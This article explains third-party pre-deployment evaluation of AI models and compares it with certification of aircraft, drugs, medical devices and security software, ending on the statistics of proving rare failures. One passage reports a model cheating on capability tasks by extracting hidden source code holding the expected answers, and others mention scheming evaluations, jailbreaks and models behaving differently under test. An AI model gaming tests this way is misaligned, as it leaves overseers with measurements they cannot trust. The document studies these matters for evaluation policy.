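# Third-party pre-deployment evaluation of AI models and what it can certify

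## What third-party pre-deployment evaluation is

Third-party pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, before its release to users, by an outside organisation that the developer does not control. The tester may be a private body or a government institute. Most of this testing concerns hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems, guiding someone through making a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research with very little human help. A model may have such an ability without showing any tendency to use it.

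The models being evaluated are general-purpose. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on enormous collections of text, code and images without deciding in advance what people will use them for. The same model can draft a letter or debug a program. With software that gives it tools and memory, it can also work alone for hours as an "agent" that runs commands and reacts to the results. Developers don't build these abilities in one at a time, so they have to measure what a new model can do. Useful and dangerous abilities also overlap, since finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

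### Thresholds, safeguards and system cards

The large developers have written frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of hazardous capability at which the company's own policy, or a law, requires extra safeguards. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering questions and answers, monitoring users, and limiting who gets access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a two-stage process. Company staff first test whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, they add safeguards, test whether those work, and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

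The company reports the outcome in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 concerns making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had put on two earlier models.

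At every step of this process, the developer is judging its own product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for adding outside evaluation: a company cannot foresee every way its product may do harm, and it has a commercial reason to finish testing on schedule. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that do outside testing, so they have a stake in the conclusion. But OpenAI, itself a developer, makes a similar case in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes outside assessment as a protection against confirming the company's own beliefs.

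### Who tests, and for what

Private evaluators include METR, a non-profit research group in California that studies whether models can carry out long, difficult tasks on their own, especially in software and AI research. Apollo Research, a British firm, looks for signs that a model would scheme, meaning that it would deceive its users or evade their oversight to pursue its own aims. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, runs the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory experiment planning and offensive hacking. The security company Irregular also published an assessment of that model.

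The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests whether AI models can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they can act autonomously. It also tests how models affect people, for example by manipulating their beliefs, and how strong the models' safeguards are. Its American counterpart is a small division of the Commerce Department that also tests new models for dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

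The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from the institute's first years, describes four methods for testing models. In automated evaluations, testers put a large set of questions to the model, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a multi-step task. A common format is "capture the flag", where the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

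The methods differ greatly in how long they take. Automated tests cover a lot in a few days, but the institute warned against drawing strong claims from them alone. Uplift studies take so long that no evaluator can run one for every danger. The institute therefore planned to start with the quicker tests and run the slower ones, which can take several weeks, only when the early results looked worrying. It did not say how often the quicker tests would miss something the slower ones would find.

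### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. METR (2026) had evaluated it beforehand under an unpaid agreement that covered only one danger, AI research and development ("AI R&D"). METR set out to assess the claims that using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and that AI had already dramatically accelerated that work while the company was developing the model. Both claims are about the company, so testing the model provides only indirect evidence about them.

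METR had access to the model through Anthropic's API for ten business days and ran five tasks in that time. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Success on this task is fairly direct evidence of a skill that AI researchers use. Another task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning using a dataset of rated arguments.

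Such tasks may be the smaller part of the evidence. When METR (2026) assessed an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, three weeks before, it relied mainly on background trends and information from the developer: scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It used its own tests to supplement these. An outside evaluator can therefore make an independent judgement while relying heavily on facts supplied by the developer.

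METR then drafted a summary of its work on Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version, which appeared in the system card. The summary includes disclaimers that METR had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's aims and conduct match what its developer intends.

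Anthropic concluded in the system card that Opus 5.5 remained far from substituting for the company's research staff and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing had produced findings "consistent with this determination", which does not imply that anyone outside the company had checked the determination itself. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, says more briefly that external evaluators, including METR and the firm Frontier Design, tested the model before release. All three accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the announcement could easily think that METR had approved the model.

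### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. METR's work on Opus 5.5 fits this definition.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. OpenAI asked for something similar when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and modify. To estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it, OpenAI had trained a version to be more capable of dangerous work in biology and hacking. Few outside organizations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI invited outside reviewers to examine its methods and results instead. It changed its training procedure in response to their comments.

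In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close to an audit. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research across the company, with far deeper access than it gets for a model test. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted material. Outsiders have to trust METR's reading of documents they cannot see, as they do with a financial auditor.

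Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets a stated requirement under stated conditions, as when an aviation regulator certifies an aircraft design. The tests described so far do not meet several parts of this definition. No regulator has authorised METR to declare a model fit for release, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that the field had no technical standards for testing hazardous capabilities. The AI Security Institute wrote in its early post that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. The institute's position has since changed, but only partly. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, its staff offer to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but say the institute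 does not seek to mandate requirements.

### Three kinds of claim

A test may support a claim about a capability, the strength of a safeguard, or how one model compares with another, and each kind of claim rests on different evidence.

A capability claim states what a model can or cannot do. METR (2026) made one about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR often expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded those attempts. METR did not regard any of these numbers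 as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. (METR gave no view on a threshold for Opus 5.5.) It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. METR's own test did little to establish the conclusion, though it may well be right.

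Safeguard claims concern the protections around a model, such as refusals and filters. Testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help despite these protections. They need the version that users will get, whereas capability tests work better on a version without refusals. OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers both versions. Anthropic made a safeguard claim about its own model when it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (an input that gets a user past the safeguards) in Opus 5.5. How strong this evidence is depends on how long and how skilfully people searched. Finding a weakness is useful immediately because the developer can fix it. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then fixed them.

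Comparison claims rate one model relative to another. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models that came out four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Comparisons can be more reliable than absolute claims because, if the testers give both models the same tasks and the same help, a flaw in the tasks will often affect both and partly cancel out. However, any mistake about the reference model carries over to the new one. Anthropic relied on a comparison when it found that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept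 Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. If the company had misjudged Mythos 5.1, it would probably have misjudged Opus 5.5 too.

### Origins

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. The first evaluation listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates from March 2023 and covers GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR was then a team within another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Governments followed in November 2023, when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (renamed in February 2025). The United States soon set up its own institute, and the two began to organise joint tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The British institute still has no legal power to demand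 access to a model. METR's list now also includes Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1, which METR tested without the developer's involvement. Those tests were third-party evaluations but not pre-deployment ones, because the models had already been released.

Outside testing before release has become routine among some leading developers in about four years, but agreement on how to interpret the results has developed more slowly. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have run out of time, equipped it badly or chosen tasks that missed the danger. Sometimes the tasks are too easy to show a model's limits. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

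## What certification means in other safety-critical industries

Aircraft, medicines, medical devices and security software can all fail in ways that no test will find, yet authorised bodies have certified them for decades. They manage this partly by limiting what each certificate covers. They also keep some control after the product goes on sale, so the original tests don't have to catch everything.

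### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the airworthiness regulations. The evidence includes engineering analysis, ground tests, simulator sessions and flight tests. Each aircraft then needs its own certificate to show that it matches the design. A type certificate has no expiry date, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it, order repairs across a fleet, or ground the fleet.

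For large airliners, the regulations require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance interprets as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this number from past records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of those due to failures in the aircraft's own systems. They therefore set a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures together, assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them. The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to each failure, not to the whole aircraft. Nobody can confirm such a low rate by flying the plane, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts and the number of parts that would have to fail together.

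This calculation doesn't work for software, because software doesn't wear out. A bug is present from the start and causes a failure whenever particular inputs trigger it. Certifiers therefore look at how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American non-profit that writes aviation standards, published in 2011. The developer has to meet 71 objectives if a software failure could be catastrophic, and 26 if the consequences would be minor. At the strictest level, developers trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercised every decision in it, and someone other than the author checks much of the work. Certifiers assume that a more rigorous process leaves fewer dangerous errors, but there is little public data on how many fewer.

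American commercial aviation has a very good safety record. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI like aviation, counts only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but the airliner's design was not to blame. Pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers also contributed to the safety record, so it doesn't prove that certification works on its own.

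When a manufacturer changes a certified aircraft design, it has to show that the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, comply with the regulations. The rest of the design can usually stay under the rules that applied when the FAA first approved it. This avoids repeating tests whose results should still hold, but someone has to judge which parts a change affects.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

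The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot command. MCAS relied on just one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

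The FAA approved the plane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. A faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX itself. Some of its employees served as "authorized representatives", who decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design complied with regulations. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but after an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure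 found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

In 2013, Boeing staff planned to present MCAS, flight-control software for the 737 MAX, as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorized to represent the FAA agreed. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure". These findings appear in a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. Its language is often harsh, but other investigators reached similar conclusions about the gaps in the FAA's knowledge.

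The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an expert panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the certification documents were not kept up to date as the MCAS software changed. Boeing had designed it for high-speed turns and later adapted it to act at low speeds too. According to the House committee, two senior Boeing managers approved a more powerful version in March 2016. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

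The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. JATR found that the rules on changed designs worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects or how they interacted with the rest of the plane and its crew, so the plane could comply with the rules and still be unsafe.

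Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work to manufacturers because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. JATR thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with enough oversight. But the FAA office that supervised Boeing was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the plane. The agency knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

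The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) summary of its MAX review were the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands. Boeing's representatives had raised both before the plane was certified. The problem was mainly that this knowledge never reached anyone who was independent and could act on it. An outside evaluator of AI may likewise not learn of known dangers if it depends on the developer to tell it what to worry about.

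Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical aircraft systems in 2020. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times even while the agency was recertifying the 737 MAX.

### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for a particular use, dose and group of patients, all stated on its label. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the approval does not certify that it works for those purposes. The law requires evidence that the drug is safe and effective for its stated use, and the FDA can withdraw approval if later evidence shows otherwise.

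According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA has traditionally asked for at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. In a typical trial, researchers randomly give some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare the results. This lets them measure what a drug does even if nobody fully understands how it works, which is the case for many drugs. But the results apply most securely to people like those in the trial who take the drug in the same way.

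Trials also miss some harms. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, so a harm that affects one patient in 5,000 will usually not appear. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 32% of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 had a significant safety event after approval, over a median follow-up of 11.7 years (reported in Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

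Of the 123 safety events, 61 were boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, 59 were safety communications, and only three were withdrawals. Usually the drug stayed on sale and doctors learned more about when to avoid it, so the events do not mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. However, safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA approved through an accelerated process or close to a deadline. Rushing may not be the cause, since drugs for serious diseases may be both more urgent and more dangerous, but the correlation is some reason to worry about rushed evaluations.

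A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found a much higher figure for cancer drugs. Of the 52 drugs it covers from 2011 to 2020, 69% had a later safety action. The figures are not directly comparable, because this study also counts ordinary new warnings.

The FDA plans to keep learning about drugs after it approves them. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that, of 110 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012, 88% had at least one legally required follow-up study or similar obligation from the start. Approval is therefore a decision to allow wider use while evidence continues to accumulate. That is reasonable when harms appear gradually and stopping sales limits the damage, but it is less reassuring for a product that could contribute to a catastrophe the first time someone misuses it.

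### Medical devices in Europe

The European Union leaves most approvals of medical devices to private companies. A manufacturer declares that its device meets the safety and performance requirements in EU law, then puts a CE mark on it. For riskier devices, a "notified body" must first examine the evidence, including technical documents and clinical data, and inspect the manufacturer's quality system. National authorities accredit and supervise these bodies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. Under the current regulation, certificates last up to five years, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw them sooner. It must also approve significant changes to the device or to how the company makes it.

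The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exploited an earlier version of this system. From 1997 its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. PIP's documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel and hid the evidence when inspectors came.

TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During that period it never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The German patient who brought the case argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

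French regulators found the unapproved gel in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. A British government review later found that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

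The Court of Justice held that EU law had not placed a general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records. They had to investigate further only when they had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found it negligent. EU rules now require surprise inspections at least once every five years and tests on samples.

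As a separate company, TÜV was more independent of PIP than Boeing's representatives were of Boeing, but it still depended on PIP for its fee and for everything it saw. The fee may have discouraged awkward questions. The more direct problem was that TÜV checked the documents describing an implant, and nobody checked that PIP was selling that implant. An AI evaluator who can only query a model over the internet has a similar problem, because it can't easily confirm that the company will release the same model. A product may also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

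Financial auditing has a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Based on that record, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors either state that some kinds of deception are outside their scope, or invest in unusually deep access and strong penalties for misrepresentation. The first option is cheaper, but the public then has to trust the company on whatever the audit excludes.

### IT security

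The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, smart cards and firewalls. The evaluation starts from a "security target", a document that states what the product should protect, against which threats and under which assumptions. The vendor usually writes it, often from a template for that type of product. The vendor pays a licensed laboratory to compare the product with the target, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

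The Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven assurance levels. At the lowest, evaluators mainly check that the product functions as its documents describe. Higher levels require them to examine the design and code in more detail and to try attacks that take more skill, and the top level requires formal mathematical methods. The levels grade how thoroughly evaluators examined the product, although people often read them as a scale of security. A product can reach a high level by passing a rigorous evaluation against undemanding security requirements.

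Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002. Its evaluation used a template that assumed a non-hostile and well-managed community of users and covered only casual or accidental attempts to breach security. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread around the world on computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The worm didn't contradict the certificate, which had never covered determined attackers on the internet. But a customer who knew only the certificate level would have known very little about that risk.

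A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. If someone finds a flaw, customers may have to choose between installing the fix, which leaves them with an uncertified version, and keeping the certified version with a known flaw. The vendor can request a quick review of a minor change, but a major change requires a new evaluation. The American scheme has largely replaced the seven assurance levels with standard templates that set specific tests for each type of product, which makes the results easier to compare. Some proposals for AI auditing also use assurance levels, which readers could misunderstand in the same way.

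### How AI testing compares

AI evaluation shares some features with each of these regimes, but it is weaker than most of them on all five points in the table.

| | Aircraft | Medicines | Medical devices in Europe | IT security | Pre-deployment AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A fixed requirement** | Airworthiness regulations, with a numerical target for catastrophic failures | A legal standard of safety and effectiveness | Safety and performance requirements in EU law | A security target, usually from the vendor | Mostly thresholds that developers write and can revise |
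| **A bounded use** | Flight limits, crew training and maintenance rules | One use, dose and group of patients, though doctors may depart from it | The purpose that the manufacturer states | One version and configuration, with stated threats | Almost any task, with whatever tools users add |
| **An understood failure mechanism** | Good for hardware, weaker for software and human error | Often incomplete, but controlled trials can measure effects | Varies with the device | Good for known types of flaw, poor for new ones | Poor: testers can rarely trace an ability or failure to its cause inside the model |
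| **Control of changes** | Changed and affected parts must comply | New uses and doses need approval | The notified body approves significant changes | A quick review or a new evaluation | The developer usually decides whether to test again |
| **Surveillance after release** | Accident reports, compulsory repairs and grounding | Reports of side effects, required studies, new warnings and withdrawal | Incident reports, inspections and recalls | Limited: people often report flaws outside the scheme | Mostly the developer's own monitoring |

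The lack of a fixed requirement is partly a choice, since governments or standards bodies could write one based on existing tests. But Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing an AI evaluation are often implicit, and that evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. Until there is more agreement, two competent evaluators could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same model.

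The poor understanding of how AI models fail is harder to make up for. Aviation engineers can add up the failure rates of parts because they know how the parts work together. Drug regulators often lack this kind of knowledge, but they can give a medicine to patients and observe the outcome they care about. AI evaluators usually can't do either. They can't calculate a model's chance of helping someone make a biological weapon from its components, and they can't run a trial in which people try to make one. They have to use safer substitute tasks and argue that the results apply to the real danger.

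Limited time and access also make AI models harder to certify. Certification takes months in aviation, whereas outside evaluators of AI models rarely get more than a few weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often receive limited access to the model and limited information about it. Companies could fix much of this. More time would improve evaluations, but evaluators would still have no requirement to judge the model against.

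### Should AI models need approval like drugs?

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Under such a system, a company could not legally sell a model until a regulator had approved it on the basis of experiments. Under most current testing, by contrast, a company can release a model even if an outside evaluator objects.

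Much of the case for approval is that it makes companies produce evidence of safety. In 1937, the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* compares AI today with the drug industry just before this disaster, because AI developers can decide which tests to run.

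The proposal also gives practical reasons why approval could work for AI. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would have few to review. These companies know far more about their models than the government does, and needing permission to sell would give them a strong reason to share that knowledge. An approval requirement might also improve the tests. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued in his history of the FDA that the agency's demands did much to shape modern clinical trials.

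But Carpenter is cautious about copying the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell describe several ways drug-style approval fits advanced AI poorly. One is that the product is hard to define. A drug has a fixed chemical composition, while developers can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or run many copies of it together. A regulator could approve a particular version with particular tools and require a new application for major changes. The 737 MAX suggests that even an experienced regulator would have difficulty deciding which changes are major.

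Carpenter and Ezell also worry about deep uncertainty. A drug regulator may not know how often a medicine will damage the liver, but it knows to look for liver damage. With AI, experts disagree about which harms are possible and can't attach sensible probabilities to many of them. *Certified Safe* accepts much of this. Its list of major challenges includes writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments to show that a model meets them.

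Supporters can answer that the FDA did not start with good methods either. The 1938 law gave it only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. An AI regulator could start with a few well-understood dangers and add others as the science improved. It would have to avoid implying that an approved model was safe in every respect, and Windows 2000 shows how easily people get that impression. This argument is more convincing for harms society can recover from, since the FDA learned a good deal from disasters.

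Another objection is that a person who misuses an AI model may harm thousands of others who never agreed to the risk, and the harm may spread. A medicine mainly endangers the patient who takes it, so the FDA can compare risks and benefits for one group of patients. A regulator of AI models could not simply borrow that method. Carpenter and Ezell think this makes approval regulation a poor fit for AI, but it could equally be a reason for stricter approval, because the victims have no opportunity to protect themselves.

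Responsibility for AI is spread among many actors. One company may train a model, another may build a product with it, and a third may use that product in a way neither expected. Approving the original model would cover only part of this process. The best response is probably for a regulator to still control the stage that involves the fewest companies, while other rules deal with particular uses.

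Approval before sale might also come too late, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before release, and thieves could steal it during that time. For this reason, *Certified Safe* borrows more from the FAA than from the FDA. Under its scheme, a company would need permission before training any model above a high threshold of computing power. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The regulator would then check the results and set conditions for use. The scheme would address dangers before release, but the government would have to supervise private research much more closely, and companies might evade the rules by using models in secret. The threshold could also cover harmless models and, if methods become more efficient, miss dangerous ones.

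Even a powerful regulator can approve products on thin evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI medical device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only three had a study that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde blames this partly on rules that let a manufacturer rely on similarity to a device already on the market. Anthropic made a similar argument about Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. After a chain of such comparisons, the newest model can be very different from the one somebody tested thoroughly, even though each step may be small and each argument correct.

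## Why testing alone cannot certify rare failures

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model on its own and sees no failures in 300 trials. The model is unlikely to fail often, but 300 trials can easily miss a rare failure. A short calculation shows how often the model might still fail.

### The rule of three

A failure here is whatever the evaluator hopes not to see. In a test of a hazardous capability, that means the model completing the dangerous task. Let p be the chance of a failure on any one trial. The chance of a clean trial is then 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds on another, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

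(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%.

The 1% limit means that a run this clean would be unlikely if the true rate were above 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The limit doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

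After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%, so reaching the same limit at 99% takes only about 50% more trials. Cutting the limit tenfold, however, requires ten times as many trials without a failure. A single failure raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n.

### One failure in a billion hours

Showing through testing that an aircraft meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With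 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

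The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, and failed independently, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers get the same ones wrong.

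Engineers can't run a test long enough to rule out that separate versions of a system fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a system runs for 100 years without two versions failing together, even though the true rate of joint failure is a thousand times what the engineers calculated. An AI developer faces the same problem if it multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of a separate filter. If each misses one attack in a thousand, both will miss one in a million only if the attacks that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter.

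Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at this level. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no information and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. A 50% chance of another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure.

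An observer with other evidence can start from a stronger belief, but then most of the final confidence comes from that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini also considered a development method's track record. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten straight successes therefore justify about 92% confidence in the eleventh project, which is far too little for a catastrophic risk.

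They concluded that no method existed for validating ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. Aviation regulators instead certify how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. Other engineering fields have not found a statistical solution either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Calculation is not a safe substitute for testing. Strigini observes in a talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), that expensive analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable are often wrong.

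### Self-driving cars

The same arithmetic makes testing difficult even for failures much more common than one in a billion hours. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

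That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars' death rate were about the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to test, because they would have fewer accidents to count.

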